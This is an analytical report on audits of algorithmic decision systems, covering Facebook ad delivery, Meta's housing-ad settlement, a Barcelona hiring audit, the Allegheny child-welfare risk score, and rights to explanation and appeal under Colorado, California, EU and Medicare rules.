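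In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann separated the software's effect from that of qualifications by comparing pairs of ads for jobs that needed the same skills but were at companies with different workforces. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more were women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. When the researchers ran the same test on LinkedIn, they found no such skew. Differences in qualifications therefore can't explain the skew on Facebook, and the LinkedIn result suggests that a platform can avoid it.

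Global Witness repeated its tests in other countries, including the Netherlands and France, and again found heavily skewed audiences. In 2023 it and local women's rights organisations took the results to equality bodies there. Under European equality law, once complainants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to show that there was none. Global Witness, which could not see inside the software, therefore did not have to prove how the skew arose.

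The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. In October 2025 France's equality regulator, the Defender of Rights, similarly found indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. It recommended that Meta change the system and report back within three months. Meta disagreed with the French decision.

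The tests led both the Dutch institute and the French regulator to find discrimination, but neither body can force Meta to comply. The Dutch institute's rulings are not binding, and the French regulator can only recommend changes and publicise a refusal. The decisions may help someone who sues, because a court will probably take them seriously. But neither body set a figure for how balanced an audience must be, and no published follow-up appears to show that audiences in either country have become more balanced yet.

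### Housing advertisements under a settlement

The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads in June 2022 and settled the same day, so no judge decided whether Meta had discriminated. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for a company of its size. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that would make the audiences for housing ads more balanced. The agreement gave a federal court oversight until June 2026.

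The new system compares the people who see an ad with everyone in the target audience who could have seen it. If women account for half of that audience but only 38% of the views, the difference, called variance in the settlement, is 12 percentage points. The system then adjusts Meta's bids in the automatic auctions that decide which ad each user sees, so that the ad wins more often for users in the underrepresented group. Meta does not ask American users their race, so it estimates the racial mix from surnames and postcodes.

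In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets. By the end of that year, 91.7% of the housing ads covered had to have a variance of 10% or less by sex, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit by estimated race. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, independently reviewed Meta's figures and found that Meta had met the targets. Meta also extended the system to US job and credit ads.

This is stronger evidence of improvement than the face-analysis audits produced, because the reviewer had access to company data and checked the system in use. But it shows only that Meta met the targets, which were less demanding than they look. In 2025 Imana, Korolova, Heidemann and Zeyu Shen criticised the targets on several grounds.

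The targets count views rather than people. If women receive 500 of an ad's 1,000 views, 500 women may have seen it once, or 100 women may have seen it five times. The targets also allow Meta to close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in both groups. If an ad for a flat used to reach 600 men and 400 women and now reaches 350 of each, the gap is gone, but 50 fewer women see the ad. Each ad counts equally, whether it has a few thousand views or millions, so Meta could have left the largest ads unbalanced as long as they were among the 8.3% allowed to miss the target for sex or the 19% for race.

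The researchers then bought real ads to test the system. It reduced the differences between groups, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. A simpler method that the researchers designed reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which showed that the loss of reach came from Meta's design and wasn't necessary for a fairer audience. Like Global Witness, the researchers had only an ordinary advertiser's access, so they could not check whether Meta actually treated large ads differently.

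A better target would count the individuals reached in each group, require that no group's number fall, and give more weight to ads that more people see. The American case still went further than the European ones, because one party had to put a number in writing and another had to check it. However, the number measured something slightly different from access to housing, and Meta's duty to keep the system under the agreement ended when the agreement expired.

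### A public employment agency

Outsiders may be unable to find the cause of a disparity even with an organisation's full cooperation. In an audit that was part of an EU-funded research project, Galdón-Clavell (2026, *Applied and Filtered*) examined records from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service. The records cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

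An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and a staff member turns it into search terms and filters for the TalentClue platform. The platform returns a list of candidates, and the same staff member picks a shortlist for the employer, who decides whom to hire. TalentClue's developer keeps its matching method secret even from the agency, so outsiders can't tell whether it involves machine learning. Staff can filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of the search terms or filters they use.

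Overall, the results looked fair. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The gaps appeared when the audit examined shortlists for particular kinds of vacancy:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
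| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

This is a real case of the problem that pooled audits in New York can hide. Women also matched with vacancies that paid €1,147 a year less on average, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

The records don't include candidates' skills or experience, however, so they can't show whether equally qualified women did worse. They also can't show whether the gaps came from employers' requirements, TalentClue's matching or the staff's choices. Any auditor, hired or not, would have had the same difficulty, because nobody had kept the necessary data.

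Some of the other findings are weaker. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but are missing from the records. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that someone may have removed them when preparing the data, which would be a fault in the records and not in the service. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted 3.5% of the time, against 11.9% for men, but the 3.5% comes from only 285 entries, about ten of which led to a shortlist. The audit adds that the agency forwarded none of them to employers, but this means little, because at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, it would have forwarded only one or two.

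A few of the audit's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports that 24% of records lack gender information, but counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and for women, which would leave almost no records without that information. It also reports that 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU were forwarded to employers, but even one candidate would be 0.4% of that group. The comparisons between men and women use much larger groups, but someone should check the data before relying on the results for smaller ones.

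The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, before the audit took place. Galdón-Clavell warns that shortlisting became rarer for everyone, with the overall rate falling from about 18% to 9%. But halving both rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's relative chances probably did improve. The audit found no record of anyone setting out to reduce the gap. If someone had published a critical audit in 2018, it would probably have received credit for the improvement. Comparing results before and after an audit therefore also requires a comparison group, such as the products from Amazon and Kairos.

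Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies record search terms, insist on access to a supplier's evaluations before buying, and monitor fairness continuously. She works for Eticas, an auditing organisation that might gain from such monitoring, but the changes in Barcelona's figures support her advice. The audit came out in August 2026 and reports no changes at the agency. Its data end four years earlier, so the disparities it found may have since grown or disappeared.

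### What the effective audits had in common

The clearest improvements followed audits that named a product and gave a figure that its developer could reproduce. Microsoft could test a new model on darker-skinned women, and Optum could count excess illnesses on its own data. Both companies also had a fairly easy remedy that didn't require giving up the product. Microsoft changed its training data, and Optum changed the outcome that its test version predicted. At least in face analysis, a fairer product was also a better one to sell, because fewer errors for darker-skinned women meant fewer errors overall.

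Naming Facebook and measuring the imbalance in who saw its job ads were not enough to change those ads in Europe. Meta disputed the complaint, and more balanced audiences may cost it or its advertisers money, so change required someone with the power to compel it. The US Justice Department had that power, but the Dutch and French equality bodies did not. Such power is most useful when an agreement measures the right outcome, because a company under legal pressure will aim for whatever the agreement measures.

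The auditors' access affected what they could explain more than whether anyone responded to their findings. Buolamwini and Gebru had only a customer's access, yet large improvements followed their audit. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the hospital's data to find the cause of the bias, which let them propose a remedy. Galdón-Clavell had five years of records but could not identify a cause, so the agency has several possible faults to look for. Public bodies sometimes open their records voluntarily, as Amsterdam did when journalists examined Smart Check, but a company with something to hide has little reason to do so.

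These cases can't show how often outside audits work, because researchers are less likely to write up audits that had no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 audits lead to a change. If researchers publish follow-ups on all 20 but on only eight of the other 80, 20 of the 28 published follow-ups, or 71%, will describe a success, although the true rate is 20%. Cases that end in a ruling or a payment, such as the Dutch student grant audit, also attract more attention than those in which the developer never replies. To estimate the true rate, researchers would have to list audits when they begin and check each system again after a fixed period, whether or not anyone had responded.

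## What auditors, staff and affected people report

Published audits rarely record why a client withheld data, and case files rarely record why a caseworker ignored a score, so researchers have to ask the people involved. Those people can usually explain what they did, but they are less reliable about the effects, because they seldom see what would have happened otherwise.

### What happens to auditors' advice

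Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, contacted 189 organisations connected with AI auditing. They carried out ten interviews and received 152 responses to an anonymous survey, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. The auditors ranked cost and companies' reluctance to be audited as their two biggest barriers. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, said that many legal teams think a company is safer if it doesn't know how much its models discriminate.

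Auditors had little influence even when they had permission to audit. Of the 43 who answered questions about what they lacked, 28 (65%) said clients would not commit to fixing problems within a set time, and 23 (53%) said they could not require changes before deployment. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the client never made.

That last figure counts auditors, not recommendations. An auditor who makes ten recommendations, each with a 15% chance of rejection, has an 80% chance of seeing at least one rejected. Clients could therefore have accepted most of the advice.

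In one survey, 58% of hired auditors and half of outside auditors lacked access to data or technical details, while none of the auditors on companies' own staff did. This fits the case for internal audits, although the survey reached only 16 hired auditors and 11 outside ones.

Auditors' accounts of their own work are harder to check. Most (82%) favoured publishing at least some documentation, but of the 43 asked for a link to their methods, only seven gave one, and only four linked to any results. Nineteen of 46 called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, and two provided documents showing that they had. Some of the others may have done so too, since several said confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing anything. Redress was one of the less examined safeguards, with about half saying they checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision.

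### Auditors under New York's law

The survey took place before New York began enforcing its audit law for hiring tools. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners during the first seven months of enforcement, after sending 42 invitations. Most of the auditors they interviewed liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly.

The auditors' main problem was getting data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the developer often holds the records and may not want to release them. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with developers, and two others ran into non-disclosure agreements. Some clients handed over very little until the first results suggested a problem. Others had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible.

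Auditors also described how easily someone could manipulate the results. The city's guidance barely covered how to sample records, so a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", according to one auditor, who denied ever doing so. Others reported that auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. If it had then assigned each applicant a sex at random, the tool would have looked fair however it treated women, because both invented groups would have contained the same mix of real men and women.

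Seventeen interviews can't show how often any of this happens. But at least one published audit used randomly generated scores, so the worry about weak rules on data is well founded.

An auditor also objected that the law compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, while older methods choose the comparison group before anyone sees the data. Suppose a fair tool selects half of all applicants, and seven groups have 100 applicants each. By chance, the highest group selection rate will average about 57%. A group with a rate of exactly 50% then gets an impact ratio of 0.88, although the tool treated everyone alike.

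The interviewees disagreed about who counts as independent. Some both audited tools and advised clients on how to fix them, and saw no conflict. One said that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Others thought that an auditor should only assess, and two of them refused the title of auditor because they sold advice. Many had audited companies they already worked with. Employers' own staff did some early audits, on the theory that another department was independent, although the city's rules exclude anyone who works for the employer.

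Advice also paid better than auditing, according to two interviewees, which adds to the pressure to keep clients happy. Auditors would gain from a broader law too, so they have an interest in criticizing its narrow scope. Auditors blamed lobbying by developers and large employers for the narrow definition of a covered tool. Groves and colleagues checked this against 46 public comments on the draft rules and found that developers had asked for narrower definitions and more control over audits. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves.

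### Why screeners overruled a risk score

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a machine-learning score since August 2016. State law requires an investigation of every report alleging abuse as the law defines it. For the remaining reports, mostly of neglect, a screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. As in Colorado, the score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the risk of foster care within two years. The first version also estimated the risk of another report. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

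Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) is by the same research team and describes about 37.5 hours with what appear to be the same 13 people, so it adds detail but is not independent confirmation.

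Staff most often overruled the score because they knew something it left out. They said the model did not properly account for the new allegation, however shocking it was. In one case, the tool recommended against investigating a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's mental health medicine. The screener decided to override it because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before. In another case, a family with a long history of public services scored 20, the maximum. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing.

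Six screeners and three supervisors said that the tool scored families too high if they had extensive public records and too low if they had few. One screener said that a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance. But the county had stopped using public assistance data in the model in November 2018, more than two years before the interviews. The screener may still have been right that families on welfare scored higher, because other public records, such as those on mental health treatment, could have raised poor families' scores.

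Staff also differed on whether to consider race. Five screeners said they considered it because they thought people reported Black families too readily. Two other screeners and three supervisors said they did not look at race.

County records support the staff's claim that they could spot bad scores. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, staff as a group partly compensated for the errors, according to earlier research that Kawakami and colleagues cite. But staff did not feel entirely free to ignore the tool. Pressure from the organisation was one of the four influences on how much they relied on it, and many still found the tool a source of tension five years after its introduction.

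### What overruling did to racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues also compared the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone, assuming it would investigate every child with a score of at least 15. Shortly before the paper's presentation, the county sent the researchers better data. The table gives the corrected figures from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*:

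| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. This is partly because the simulated rule selects more children for investigation, about 59% of those in the table, compared with 47% for staff. But investigating only the children in the default category, about a quarter of the total, would still have left a gap of 11.7 points.

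However, the county never planned to let the tool decide alone, and the gap barely changed compared with the staff's earlier decisions. The correction also reversed a result on accuracy. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff in the original data, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

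*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers a longer period, 2010 to 2019, and 79,725 reports. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Introducing the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65%.

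This is hard to reconcile with the staff's explanation that their judgement narrowed the gap, because the gap narrowed most where the default gave them less room to use it. Staff had been investigating high-scoring Black families more often than white families with similar scores, and the default probably led to more investigations of those white families. In the Colorado trial, which Grimon and Mills ran without a default, the racial gap narrowed among low-scoring children instead.

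Both Allegheny findings can be true, because the gap can be smaller when staff use the tool than with either alone. The 2026 result is not conclusive, though. It compares the years before and after the tool was introduced, so another change at the time could have contributed, and the overall gap widened again in later years. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped to build the tool and still work with the county.

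Staff are poorly placed to judge an overall pattern like this because each sees one report at a time. The researchers also showed them figures on the racial gap before asking for their thoughts, and asked in 2021 about decisions made between 2016 and 2018. One supervisor said that reducing the gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

### Applicants and families

The students who searched employers' websites for New York's audits and notices overwhelmingly found the search difficult, slow and frustrating, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Some audits were in the footer of a website, and others were in a list of frequently asked questions, a drop-down menu or a PDF. Even among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, the researchers found only 14 audits and 12 notices.

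The students had up to half an hour for each employer. At that pace, someone applying for 50 jobs could spend 25 hours looking and find two or three audits. Real applicants would probably do worse, because the students were trained for the search and knew the documents might exist. The students weren't applying for the jobs themselves, so the study can't show whether an applicant who found a bad audit would withdraw, complain or apply anyway.

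Families have had even less opportunity to describe how a score affected them. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites earlier studies in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools. A parent who likes a proposal may feel differently after being investigated. In Allegheny, even the caseworker who visits the home does not see the score, so a family would have trouble finding out how it affected their case.

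### Where the groups agree and differ

Auditors and applicants both report problems with notices about automated decisions. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked mandatory audits first among 13 possible regulations and mandatory notices second. New York then required notices, but two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees doubted that notices and audits helped applicants make an informed choice. The students' experience suggests they were right. Both research teams recommend collecting the audits in one public place, which would help applicants who already know about the law.

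The groups want different things from an audit. Applicants want to know whether a tool will treat them fairly, but one interviewee told Groves and colleagues that meeting candidates' needs was not the auditor's responsibility when the client was a company. Opinions also differ on how to oversee auditors. Accreditation was among the least popular options in the 2022 survey, but Groves and colleagues concluded from the New York interviews that auditors need clearer standards and more oversight. The two studies asked different people, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

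Auditors and staff also lack information about what happens after a decision. In the 2022 survey, 42% of auditors said they needed reports of harm from systems in use and could not get them. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, screeners normally never learned what happened to the families they did or did not refer for investigation, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. A risk score does not include that information either, so a screener can confidently overrule the score for years without learning whether those decisions were good.

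The county could give screeners some of this information from records it already holds. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap in decisions for each of 29 screeners and found that the gaps varied less after the county introduced the tool. A supervisor could show screeners their own gaps, but only after they had made enough decisions for the figures to be reliable. If half the reports are about Black children, the typical chance error in a screener's gap is about 22 percentage points with 20 reports and about 5 with 400.

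## Appeals and complaints: what the records show

Appeals can show an organisation which of its decisions were wrong, but only if the people affected manage to make one. They have to learn that the organisation used a system, get an explanation, correct any wrong data, persuade someone to look again, and win. Here are invented figures for 1,000 applicants whom a screening tool wrongly rejected:

| Step | Share who get this far from the step before | People left |
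|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected | | 1,000 |
| Learn that a tool scored them | 40% | 400 |
| Ask for an explanation | 25% | 100 |
| Request a review | 50% | 50 |
| Win a reversal | 60% | 30 |

The company reverses most of the decisions it reviews but only 3% of its mistakes. If its reviewers reversed 90% of the decisions they reviewed, 45 people would win, compared with 60 if twice as many people asked for an explanation. Real records usually start at the fourth step, because a company can count the requests it gets but not the people who never knew they could make one.

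The little evidence on the earlier steps suggests that more people drop out there than at later steps. New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. In a 2023 survey of insured Americans by KFF, a health research organisation, only about four in ten knew they had a legal right to have a government agency or an independent medical expert review their insurer's refusal.

### Colorado's replacement law

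Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement in May.

The older law aimed to prevent discrimination before anyone had to complain. According to Plural Policy's summary, *SB24 205* (2024), courts would presume that a deployer had used reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year, notified people, and let them seek corrections and appeal. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). It keeps notice, correction and review, so finding a tool's faults is now left mostly to people who have been rejected.

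The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. It covers a system whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The deployer must give notice before using the system, though a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in it, explain the person's rights, and provide a simple way to find out who developed the system, which version it was and where the data came from.

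The person can then correct factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores. This would not help Joan, because her CV is accurate and she did spend three years away from work. She would need the other right, a review by someone who is trained, looks at the original evidence, has the authority to overrule the decision and "does not default to the system output". The Washington experiment shows that the last condition may be hard to meet.

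Deployers have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a company rejects 2,000 applicants and each review takes half an hour, 100 requests would take 50 hours, while requests from all 2,000 would take 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one person. The company could therefore argue that it can afford reviews only as long as few people request them.

The details depend on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The August draft from the Colorado Attorney General (2026) listed seven factors for judging what is reasonable, including the size of the harm, whether it can be reversed, and the cost of the review. It also required deployers to give the main reasons for the decision, which the statute does not mention. A reference to "internal standards" would not be enough, and if a score was a main reason, the deployer would have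 to disclose it. A deployer that could not explain how its system had influenced the decision would be breaking the law, so using a model that nobody can interpret would be risky.

The same draft would make it easier to correct data. If the deployer got a fact from someone else and had no documents to support it, the affected person's word would be enough to prove it wrong. Where possible, the deployer would also have to suspend the adverse decision until it had corrected the data. Reviewers could not use an automated system. Whenever feasible, they also could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate.

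The attorney general revised the draft in October, and business groups still objected. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce criticised a presumption that a system influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome matched. The Chamber argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may agree with a tool for independent reasons. That is true of any single decision, but without the presumption an applicant would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, whereas the employer can rebut the presumption with records of an independent review.

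Consumer advocates thought the draft was too weak. A lawyer for the privacy group EPIC testified in October that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

The Act has broad exemptions. Most health-care providers and health insurers covered by federal privacy law are exempt, except when they act as employers or assess patients for financial help. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate law on algorithms count as compliant. The Act also excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, so a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check might not be covered.

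Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. An applicant can't sue under the Act if an employer ignores her request, although she can still sue for discrimination under other laws. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, if a fix is possible. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust.

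From 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and the time given to fix violations. The General Assembly did not require anyone to report how many people request a review or how many win. Deployers must keep records for three years, so the figures may well exist, but the public would have no way to tell whether people were using their rights.

### California's choice between opting out and appealing

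California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027 but cover fewer systems. They apply only to businesses that meet a threshold, such as annual revenue of about $28 million (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), and only to systems that make decisions without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

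A recruiter who just passes on each score would fail that test, so the employer would be covered. But, as in New York, the employer is the first to judge whether the rules cover it. If the recruiter properly weighs the score against an interview, the tool is probably covered in Colorado but not in California.

A covered business must give notice before it uses the system. It must also either let people opt out and have their case decided another way, or let them appeal afterwards to a person who can overturn the decision. The business chooses which to offer. An opt-out prevents the harm, but only for people who expect it. Joan had no reason to think that a tool would mishandle her career gap, so she probably wouldn't have opted out. An appeal is more useful to someone who has just been rejected, though by then the employer may have filled the job.

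In hiring, the employer is exempt from offering either if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. To prove that the exemption doesn't apply, Joan might need to show that the tool discriminates, which would require figures on other applicants. She could still ask how the tool had processed her information and what result it gave. If she learned that she was denied the interview because of the gap, she could complain to a regulator, but the rules would not entitle her to a review of the decision.

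### Europe's rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

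The word "solely" could have made this right easy to avoid. A credit agency could claim that it only supplies a score, while the lender could claim that its staff make the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The court dealt with explanations of automated decisions in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, but the information it gave her suggested her credit was good, which did not explain the refusal.

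The court ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, but not to give her a complex formula that she could not use to understand or challenge it. Joan, for example, might be told that she scored 54, that the cut-off was 60, and that she would have scored 71 without the gap, so that she would know what to contest.

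Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company can't simply refuse on that ground. It has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. This makes the right much stronger, but few people would take a dispute over a €10 phone contract to the EU's highest court. The ruling also came about three years after a Vienna court referred the case.

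Article 86 of the AI Act, whose timetable the EU changed in 2026, fills part of the remaining gap by covering decisions that people make with the help of most kinds of high-risk system, including hiring tools. If a decision significantly affects someone and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't provide this right. It gives no right to a correction, review or reversal, so someone who receives a good explanation may still have to rely on data protection or discrimination law to change the outcome.

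### Refusals of care in Medicare Advantage

The best American figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older and disabled Americans get public health insurance. These plans require advance approval for some care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests that year, or 6.4%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those. No comparable count seems to exist for hiring tools or credit scores.

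Not all of these refusals involved AI, and the figures don't separate those that did. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, a large insurer, refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that software caused the increase.

Federal rules already require a doctor or another qualified health professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it, so the high reversal rate doesn't prove that automated decisions are bad. It also doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless, because doctors who appeal often send records the insurer had not seen. A refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence available and still have denied someone care they were entitled to.

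If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, so patients don't drop out at that stage by failing to file again. This rule applies only after a first appeal, and nobody appealed 88% of refusals.

### How many wrong decisions may stand

The figures for 2023 imply about 374,000 appeals, of which about 306,000 succeeded. Nobody appealed the other 2.83 million refusals. If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *w* the share of appeals that succeed, and *r* the share of unappealed refusals that would have been reversed on appeal, then

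wrong refusals left standing for each one reversed = (1 − *a*)*r* / (*aw*)

With *a* at 0.117 and *w* at 0.817, about 9.2*r* wrong refusals remain in place for each one reversed on appeal. If unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, *r* would also be 0.817, and about 7.5 wrong refusals would remain for each one reversed, or 2.3 million in total. Even if *r* were only 0.11, about as many wrong refusals would remain as appeals had reversed.

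The 2.3 million is almost certainly too high because people who appeal are not a random sample. They are more likely to have a strong case, a doctor willing to help, and a treatment worth the trouble. Here is an invented population of 1,000 refusals that would produce nearly the same published figures:

| | Refusals | Share appealed | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 300 | 32% | 96 |
| Right | 700 | 3% | 21 |
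| All | 1,000 | 11.7% | 117 |

If reviewers reverse every wrong refusal that is appealed and uphold every correct one, 96 of the 117 appeals succeed, or 82%. Yet only 30% of all refusals were wrong, and 204 wrong refusals still stand because they were never appealed. At the same rate, about 650,000 of 3.2 million refusals would be wrong and still stand.

Selection can also work the other way, because some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, can't follow the letter, or pay for the treatment themselves. Others may get the care after their doctor submits a corrected request, and the original refusal still counts as unappealed even though it did little lasting harm. The appeal figures alone can't show how large these groups are.

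A random sample of refusals includes those that nobody appealed, which appeal records leave out. The inspector general of the US health department had experts re-examine 250 refusals of prior authorisation from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In a 2022 report, the office estimated that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them.

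If the same share applied in 2023, about 416,000 refusals would have broken the rules. Even if every successful appeal had overturned one of these, at least 110,000 would have stood. The true number would be higher, because some successful appeals must have involved refusals that followed the rules when the insurer made them, such as those where a document was missing. This estimate is rough, since the sample was small and came from a different year, but it is a much better guide than the 82% reversal rate. It suggests that most refusals followed the rules and that many wrong ones still stood.

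### Disputes with online platforms

Social media users have an easier route. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give its reasons and say whether it used automation. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform for free. If that fails, they can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, usually at little or no cost to them. As with Medicare, not every decision involves AI.

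The European Commission reported in 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems over two years, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Independent bodies handled far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

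Very few failed complaints go on to independent review. About 115 million complaints to platforms failed. At a rate of 1,800 disputes every six months, the independent bodies would have reviewed 7,200 in two years, or about one for every 16,000 failed complaints. This comparison is rough because the dispute figure covers only three platforms and the bodies were still new. But even if better publicity increased their cases a hundredfold, they would still review fewer than 1% of failed complaints.

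Platforms' lower reversal rates don't show that they make better first decisions than health insurers, because the rates also depend on how easy it is to appeal. Complaining to a platform can take a few clicks, so people with weak cases complain too, which lowers the success rate. Appealing a decision about medical care takes paperwork and often a doctor's time, which discourages people with weak cases and many with strong ones. A deployer that makes appeals easier may therefore see its reversal rate fall while it corrects more mistakes.

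The 52% is also hard to interpret because Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, can decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the disputed content. Some reversals may therefore reflect missing content rather than a bad decision by the platform. The bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms, so a user who wins may not get the account back.

### What one appeal cannot reveal

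Reviewers who consider appeals one at a time could miss unfairness to a group, even if every wrongly rejected person appealed. In November 2019, for example, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. After his posts spread, her limit was raised to match his. This solved the couple's problem but didn't tell other women with low limits whether the lender, Goldman Sachs, had treated them fairly.

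New York's financial regulator then examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Hansson's complaint was useful because it prompted the investigation, but the regulator needed data on all applicants to answer his question.

Supporters of complaint systems reply that many complaints together can reveal patterns that a single complaint can't. The strongest example is a complaint built on group figures from the start, such as those Global Witness took to the Dutch and French equality bodies about Facebook's job ads. Ordinary complaints can also help if someone sorts them by reason. If 12 of 20 complaints about a hiring tool mention time spent caring for a relative, an auditor knows to test that feature of a CV first.

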